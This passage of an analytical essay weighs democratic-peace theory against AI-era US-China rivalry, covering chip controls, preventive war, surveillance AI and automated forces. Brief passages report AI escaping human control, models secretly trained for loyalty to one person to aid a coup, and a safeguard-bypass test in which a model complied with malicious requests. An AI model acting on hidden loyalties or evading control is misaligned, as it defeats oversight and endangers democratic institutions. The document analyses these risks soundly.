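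Only the systemic claim, that a more democratic world has less war, connects the research to a promise of peace. If China became a democracy, the mixed pair would become a democratic one, and Oneal and Russett's results suggest that other pairs of states would also be less likely to fight. Corr's reading of the 2024 plan comes closest to this argument. But Amodei himself observed in that essay that American policymakers once expected free trade to liberalize China, and it did not. *2028* does not make democratizing China a goal.

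The coalition Washington has built also extends beyond democracies. Pax Silica, its initiative to secure AI supply chains, admitted Israel and Qatar within 48 hours of each other in January 2026, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon*. Qatar is a monarchy, so some relations within the coalition are between a democracy and a non-democracy.

### How large a lead chip controls could give

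Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told a Senate committee in December 2025 that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor in whether China could catch up (Chhabra 2025). *2028* cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much total computing performance as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites a study in which tighter export controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) puts the current ratio of US to Chinese compute at about nine to one.

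Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. If each further tenfold increase adds the same amount of time, then:

lead in months = T × log₁₀(compute ratio), with T between 12 and 24

A compute ratio of nine gives a lead of 11 to 23 months, and a ratio of 11 gives 12 to 25 months, close to Anthropic's target. A commenter replying to Abu Baker (2026) in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* found a smaller gap by comparing scores on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, reached a score that an American model had first passed six months earlier. By the same rule, a six-month gap corresponds to a compute ratio of about two or three.

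Anthropic attributes China's progress to smuggled chips, computing power rented in other countries, and distillation, in which a laboratory trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. The smuggling and renting appear substantial. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If these chips explain China's progress, stricter enforcement of export controls should widen democracies' lead.

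But a country's total computing power is a poor guide to how capable any single model will be, because companies divide their chips among many projects and customers. Distillation also lets a laboratory copy some of a rival's progress without matching its computing power. Chip controls probably slow Chinese laboratories, but a durable lead of one to two years is still a forecast.

### Attacking before the lead is decisive

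A growing lead in AI would alarm China's government before the lead was large enough to deter it. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine. FP Analytics warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort if it believed American companies were close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans at most intellectual work. Scholars use the term "preventive war" for a war that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later.

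Suppose two states disagree over something worth 1, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. The state that is falling behind has a 40 percent chance of winning today, so fighting is worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to it. Once its rival's lead is decisive, its chance falls to 10 percent and fighting is worth nothing. The rival could then take everything without provoking a war. If the weaker state foresees this, it will do better by fighting now, unless its rival can credibly promise to leave it at least 0.3.

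The cost of war makes a large difference. If it were 0.5, fighting today would be worth −0.1 and the weaker state would wait. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so an open attack would be extremely damaging. It would become more tempting mainly if China thought AI was about to make its nuclear deterrent useless. Sabotage or cyberattacks on data centres would be less damaging and are therefore more plausible, though either could escalate.

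Amodei's offer to share the benefits of AI could serve as the promise the weaker state needs. He hopes the whole world will eventually join the coalition. But members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties. For the Chinese Communist Party, that would mean giving up some of the tools it uses to stay in power, so it has reason to see the offer as a demand for political change.

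Some critics think that talk of a race helps create one. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, argued in 2025 that there was little evidence of a Chinese state effort to race to AGI, and that the American belief in such a race was dangerous. Anthropic points to the tens of billions of dollars Beijing has put into AI and semiconductors. That spending shows China wants to be a leading AI power, but a government interested mainly in economic growth might spend as much.

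Distrust is growing on the Chinese side. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a widely shared post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher. Liu wrote that other companies would build better models whatever he did, so he had no choice but to join the arms race, and that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. His post shows how an American company's attempt to stay ahead can motivate its competitors, though it isn't government policy.

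### Racing, safety and talks

In his 2024 essay *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark called the coalition strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security. "Entente" was Amodei's name for the plan. Tegmark's main objection is that nobody knows how to control AGI, so the country that builds it first could lose control of it and gain nothing. He wants governments to permit only AI that its makers can show to be controllable.

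Bauschard sees a related contradiction in Amodei's September essay, which warns that AI could escape human control but treats Chinese AI as a weapon that China would control. This is a little unfair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects might lose control of their systems, and that if they didn't, they could use them to dominate democracies.

Amodei answers the wider objection by arguing that a close race would be worse. He told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that if the two countries were evenly matched, nothing would stop either from pushing ahead. *2028* adds that close competition would press companies to release models before testing them properly and make governments reluctant to regulate. It argues that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions, citing a US government test that used a common technique for bypassing safeguards. A DeepSeek model complied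 with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests in the test, compared with 8 percent for American reference models.

A lead helps safety only if the leader is willing to use it up. With a six-month lead, American companies could delay their models by up to six months without falling behind, but each month of delay would shrink the lead by a month unless China slowed too. A government determined to keep a lead of one to two years would have little time to spend on safety. Parrack is more optimistic, arguing that the American advantage in compute leaves room for a slowdown. But American companies also compete with each other. Leicht and Singer (2026) warn in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that if a single major developer refused to slow down, almost as much risk would remain as before.

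Anthropic also expects a large American advantage to make talks with China more productive, though it gives no historical example. The early response was hostile. Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay further proof that the United States was seeking technological hegemony. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to restrict its access to chips and widen the American lead. A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), made a similar point about his description of China as a grave danger.

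This doesn't show how Beijing would respond to a much larger lead. Leicht and Singer think Beijing's position could change if Chinese companies saw dangerous behaviour in their own models, in which case shared evidence of risk would matter more than the size of the gap. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged both governments to discuss loss of control and a slower pace at a dialogue planned for September 2026, without waiting for the gap to widen.

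Any agreement would also need verification, and Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, doubts that a closed coalition could provide it. Inspectors need access to the sites where dangerous work happens, including those in rival states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and International Atomic Energy Agency inspections covered rivals as well as allies. Ryan concedes that verification can fail, as when the United States rejected an inspection protocol for biological weapons in 2001, but sees this as a reason to start designing it early.

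### Export controls and expected trade

If trade helps keep states at peace, as supporters of the commercial peace believe, restricting it could make war more likely. The political scientist Dale Copeland, in a 1996 article and a later book, argued that the effect of trade on peace depends on how much trade a state expects in the future. A state that depends on trade has much to gain from peace if it expects the trade to continue, but if it expects to lose access to goods it needs, it has a reason to fight before it grows weaker.

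His reasoning can be written as:

value of peace = pB − (1 − p)C

Here p is the chance that trade continues, B is the benefit if it does, and C is the harm of losing it after the economy has come to rely on it. Let B and C both be 10, and suppose war is worth −2. If p is 0.9, peace is worth 9 − 1 = 8. If p is 0.3, peace is worth 3 − 7 = −4, and war looks better. War becomes the better option once p falls below 0.4, although current trade may be the same. The danger is therefore greatest when a state depends on a supplier and expects to be cut off. A self-sufficient state, with B and C at zero, would still prefer peace, which would be worth 0 to it.

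Copeland's best-known example is Japan, which relied on American oil and attacked the United States in December 1941, a few months after Washington cut off the supply. The case also shows why the theory is hard to test. The embargo was a response to Japanese expansion, so the two countries were already hostile before they lost the trade.

The United States has sent Beijing conflicting signals on chip exports. The Trump administration halted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). It later began approving sales of the more powerful H200 case by case, but very few had reached China by July 2026, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

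TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips in other countries. A Commerce Department rule tightened controls on that access from 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). In the same week, Bessent said that no further limits on older Nvidia chips were needed, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

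Congress may soon make the policy harder to reverse. On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three bills on chip exports to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the bills would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, while H200 sales could continue case by case. Legal sales of advanced chips were already small, so the ban might barely change trade figures. It would do more to lower expectations of future sales, because a president cannot lift a statutory ban as easily as the administration reversed its H20 decision.

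Stuttaford (2026) writes in *Nvidia* that Beijing might retaliate for the American restrictions. Retaliation would give each country less reason to expect trade with the other to continue.

Copeland's theory implies that the American controls increase the risk of war, but probably not by much yet. Chips are only part of the trade between the two countries, and Beijing still has some hope of buying American ones. Invading Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made, would not secure a supply the way capturing oil fields might, because the factories depend on foreign equipment and materials. But it could deny those chips to the United States.

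The danger grows with the importance of AI. If frontier models determine military power, as Amodei expects, then losing access to the chips behind them would be a very large harm, which raises C in the formula. Controls strict enough to secure a decisive lead would also be the most likely to convince China that it will be cut off. Salib proposes using the threat of reduced trade to obtain a slowdown that binds both countries. By Copeland's reasoning, this would be safer than an indefinite ban, provided Beijing believed that trade would continue if it kept to the agreement.

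## How AI could change regimes from within

AI might change the regimes of both the United States and China, although people who argue for democratic leadership in AI mostly assume these regimes will stay as they are. It could make autocrats harder to overthrow, leave governments less dependent on their citizens, and help elected leaders escape the checks on their power. The best evidence so far is about surveillance in China.

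### Facial recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether Chinese police buy facial-recognition AI in response to unrest, and whether the technology reduces unrest. They measured unrest using 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of news reports. To track purchases, they searched almost three million government contracts and found about 28,000 between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies. One police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

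The researchers followed each prefecture, an administrative area below the province, quarter by quarter. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, police purchases of the technology in the next quarter were about 0.2 standard deviations higher. Troubled areas might have been buying more AI anyway, so the researchers also looked only at unrest they could predict from local weather and from whether people were protesting elsewhere in China that day. The effect was then larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

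It is harder to tell whether the technology suppresses protest, because police buy more of it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore studied unrest during weather that usually brings people onto the streets. That weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest in prefectures whose stock of police AI was one standard deviation higher. For AI and surveillance cameras combined, the reduction was about half. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no detectable difference, which suggests that the result doesn't simply reflect better local government.

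The finding about purchases is solid, but the one about suppression is weaker. Nobody assigned the AI at random, and in the simplest version of the test the estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level. The data also cover only unrest that reached the news, and reported unrest could fall while people remain just as discontented. The researchers don't claim that AI is the main source of China's political stability.

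The purchases also helped the companies. Within two years of winning a first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products. It was also about three times as likely to begin exporting.

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, studied who buys surveillance AI abroad. They found 1,636 international deals between 2008 and 2021. China was the seller in 250 of them and the United States in 215. After allowing for its exports of other advanced technologies, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American exports showed no such bias.

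In one study, autocracies and weak democracies bought more surveillance AI from China in years of domestic unrest, and the quality of their elections tended to decline at the same time. This doesn't show that the AI caused the decline, because governments may have bought it as part of a wider crackdown. Mature democracies made more deals for surveillance AI overall, averaging 18 each compared with 8.5 for other countries, but the study found no similar decline in election quality when they bought from China.

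The data in both studies end by 2021, before language models could cheaply read and summarize what people write. More recent evidence is mostly anecdotal. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that a user with probable links to a Chinese government body had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a tool that would analyze the travel and police records of Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people. The request shows what some officials want, but not that the tool exists or would prevent protest.

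### Rulers who need fewer people

Beraja and colleagues also found that police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought facial-recognition AI. If AI eventually replaces far more workers and officials, governments could resemble rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil. A government with oil money does not need to tax its people heavily, so it has less reason to educate or consult them. It can also use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

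*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence without a sudden AI takeover, applies this argument to AI. States have always needed people to work, pay taxes, run offices and fight. If AI did most of the work, it would generate most of the tax revenue. If it staffed the police and the army, a government would no longer have to fear officers refusing orders or standing aside during an uprising.

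Some historical evidence supports the idea that governments share power when they need people. Von Knebel notes in *Tearing at the Seams* (2026) that most European countries introduced universal suffrage around the time of major wars, when governments needed mass armies and the taxes to pay for them. Elites had another reason to make concessions because industrial employers needed educated workers. Automation would weaken both incentives. But von Knebel also mentions that if autonomous weapons spread widely, rulers might again have to appease people who could rebel, although terrorists could get the weapons too.

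The comparison with oil is open to dispute. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods in a 2011 study and found that greater reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more autocratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one. Some autocrats with oil also spend heavily on their people. Oman cut child mortality from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states like Oman's when they fear a revolt. If AI surveillance removed that fear, rulers would lose the incentive to spend.

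The argument has another weakness when applied to democracies. Pensioners pay little income tax and don't serve in the army, but politicians court them because they vote. Automation might give elites less reason to tolerate elections, but citizens whose labour the state no longer needed would keep the power of their votes unless someone rigged or abolished elections.

If that happened, selectorate theory suggests that leaders might try less hard in war. In the earlier example, a leader with 1,000 supporters tried harder because the extra effort was worth 0.3 to each supporter and took 20 units from their private rewards, or 0.02 each. If AI let the leader rule with 50 supporters, each would give up 20/50 = 0.4 for a gain of 0.3, so the leader would stop trying harder.

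The country would then be a more tempting target, and its leader would have less to fear from losing a war. If two democracies changed this way, they would lose the restraint that the theory says keeps peace between them.

But AI could also reduce the resources needed to fight. If the same war effort took 10 units instead of 20, each of the 50 supporters would give up only 0.2, and the leader would try harder after all. The leader would then hold back only if the number of supporters fell below 34. Cheaper weapons would help attackers as well, so greater effort by the defender might not deter them.

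A leader who no longer needed workers and soldiers would still need the owners of chips, data centres and AI models, who could become a new winning coalition. If a handful of companies owned all of these, the leader could keep them loyal with contracts and favours, much as dictators now do with generals. Broader ownership would make loyalty more expensive to buy and keep the coalition larger.

Oil states offer a rough guide to how governments might behave abroad if AI freed them from depending on taxpayers. The political scientist Jeff Colgan found that oil exporters were especially aggressive when their leaders had come to power through revolution, as Muammar Gaddafi did in Libya. Independence from taxpayers may therefore be most dangerous when a ruler already has ambitions abroad.

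### Backsliding and AI-enabled coups

Democracies can also weaken from within. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025, based on ratings by country experts from the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project at the University of Gothenburg. Forty-four countries were becoming more autocratic, up from 12 in 2005, while 18 were becoming more democratic. The report no longer classes the United States as a liberal democracy, a status the country had held for over 50 years. Its measure of legislative constraints on the president fell by a third in 2025, though American elections remained stable.

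The size of the global decline in democracy depends on how it is measured. Democracy is back to its 1978 level if countries are weighted by population, and to its 1995 level, 10 percent below its 2012 peak, if they are weighted equally. Our World in Data (2022, updated April 2026) concludes that the leading measures all show a substantial decline but that its extent is uncertain and limited. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that objective indicators, such as how often incumbents lose elections, show little decline worldwide, and that experts may have become more pessimistic.

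Not much of this backsliding can be due to AI. The population-weighted average peaked in 2003, long before capable language models existed. Media censorship, the most common tactic, appears in 32 of the 44 countries according to Nord and colleagues, and governments practised it long before AI. The closest evidence of a direct link comes from Beraja and colleagues, who find that declining elections and purchases of Chinese surveillance AI are correlated, but the decline may have led to the purchases.

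AI could also change a regime more suddenly. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that it could let a small group seize power even in an established democracy. A coup normally needs many people to cooperate, and any of them might refuse. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow failed partly because soldiers and KGB commandos would not storm the Russian parliament.

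AI systems might not refuse to help with a coup. A head of government could commission military AI that obeys one person rather than the law. Someone at an AI company could secretly train models to be loyal to them, and the army might later adopt those models. A few people with sole access to the most capable systems could use them to plan a coup and hack their opponents. Davidson and his colleagues recommend training AI to refuse to help with coups, checking models for hidden loyalties and sharing access to the most powerful systems.

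No such coup has happened, and most versions of the scenario require armed forces to give AI much more authority than they have so far. The possibility is still a serious problem for the argument that democracies should lead in AI. The country with the best models would also have the best tools for a coup, and if one succeeded, an autocrat would inherit that country's military advantage.

### Party regimes and personal dictators

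Some autocracies are more likely to start conflicts than others. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), Jessica Weeks classified autocracies by whether other elites could punish the leader and whether the regime was civilian or military. Using data from 1946 to 1999, she found that civilian regimes whose elites could punish the leader were about as likely as democracies to start militarized disputes. Military juntas started more disputes, and so did personalist regimes, in which no party, army or other elite checks the ruler.

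Weeks explained this partly by what happens to leaders who fail. Party officials can remove a leader who starts a foolish war, but a personal dictator has usually made sure that nobody can. Personal dictators have also often taken power by force, and they tend to surround themselves with people who are afraid to contradict them. The pattern could have other causes, since violent regions may produce both personal dictators and international disputes.

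AI's effect on war may therefore depend on whether it protects a ruling party or a single ruler. In China, local police agencies bought facial recognition to control the public, which helps the Communist Party as a whole. Weeks's results give no reason to think that a more secure party would start more disputes. But if a ruler used AI to spy on senior officials and replace the officers who might mount a coup, a party regime could turn into a personalist one. An AI-enabled coup in a democracy would probably create a personalist regime directly, because its leader would need few helpers.

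### Automated forces and the cost of war

Kant expected citizens to oppose wars they would have to fight and pay for. Automated forces would reduce how many of them have to fight. In survey experiments by James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke, Americans were more willing to support military action with drones than with ground troops.

Lower risk to soldiers can also weaken the legal need for consent. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that American air operations over Libya, which included drone strikes, were not "hostilities" that required approval from Congress. One reason it gave was that the operations put few Americans in danger.

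On the other hand, losing a machine creates less pressure to retaliate than losing a crew. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, Donald Trump called off a planned strike, saying an estimated 150 deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Automation could thus make governments quicker to use force but less likely to escalate afterward.

War would still burden citizens in other ways. Von Knebel suggests that the need to fund wars through taxes might still restrain governments. Taxes would no longer have this effect if most government revenue came from AI companies, as the comparison with rentier states assumes. Even then, robots at the front could not protect cities from missiles or power grids from cyberattacks. Automation would therefore weaken Kant's argument most in distant wars against much weaker countries, where it was never very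 convincing. A war between the United States and China would still be disastrous for the people of both countries.

### Fewer transitions but lasting mixed pairs

If AI makes autocracies harder to overthrow, it could prevent some wars. In work that began in 1995, Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder argued that countries are especially likely to go to war when they have started to become democratic but still have weak institutions. Politicians begin to compete for votes before courts, parties and independent media are strong enough to restrain them. Members of the old elite who fear losing power turn to nationalism, and then find it hard to back down. Serbia under Slobodan Milošević is one of their examples.

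Vipin Narang and Rebecca Nelson challenged this in 2009. They found that the statistical link between incomplete democratization, weak institutions and war depended entirely on wars around the break-up of the Ottoman Empire before the First World War. Mansfield and Snyder defended their theory in a reply, but evidence from one empire's collapse is a poor basis for general predictions. It is therefore doubtful that blocking transitions would make war less likely. Blocking them would also keep autocracies from becoming stable democracies, and so prevent new pairs of democracies from forming.

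Mixed pairs would last longer as a result. Nord and colleagues count 87 democracies and 92 autocracies, which form 87 × 92 = 8,004 mixed pairs. That is about half of all pairs of countries and almost the maximum of 8,010 possible with 179 countries. If AI froze every regime as it is now, the pairs most prone to disputes would remain about as common as they could be.

Further backsliding would barely reduce the number of mixed pairs. If ten more democracies became autocracies, mixed pairs would fall to 7,854, while democratic pairs would fall from 3,741 to 2,926. But most pairs of countries are far apart and have little to fight over, so which countries change matters more than how many. If the United States became an autocracy, it would no longer form a mixed pair with China, and the regressions would predict fewer disputes between them. But it would form mixed pairs with Canada, Japan and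 most of Europe.
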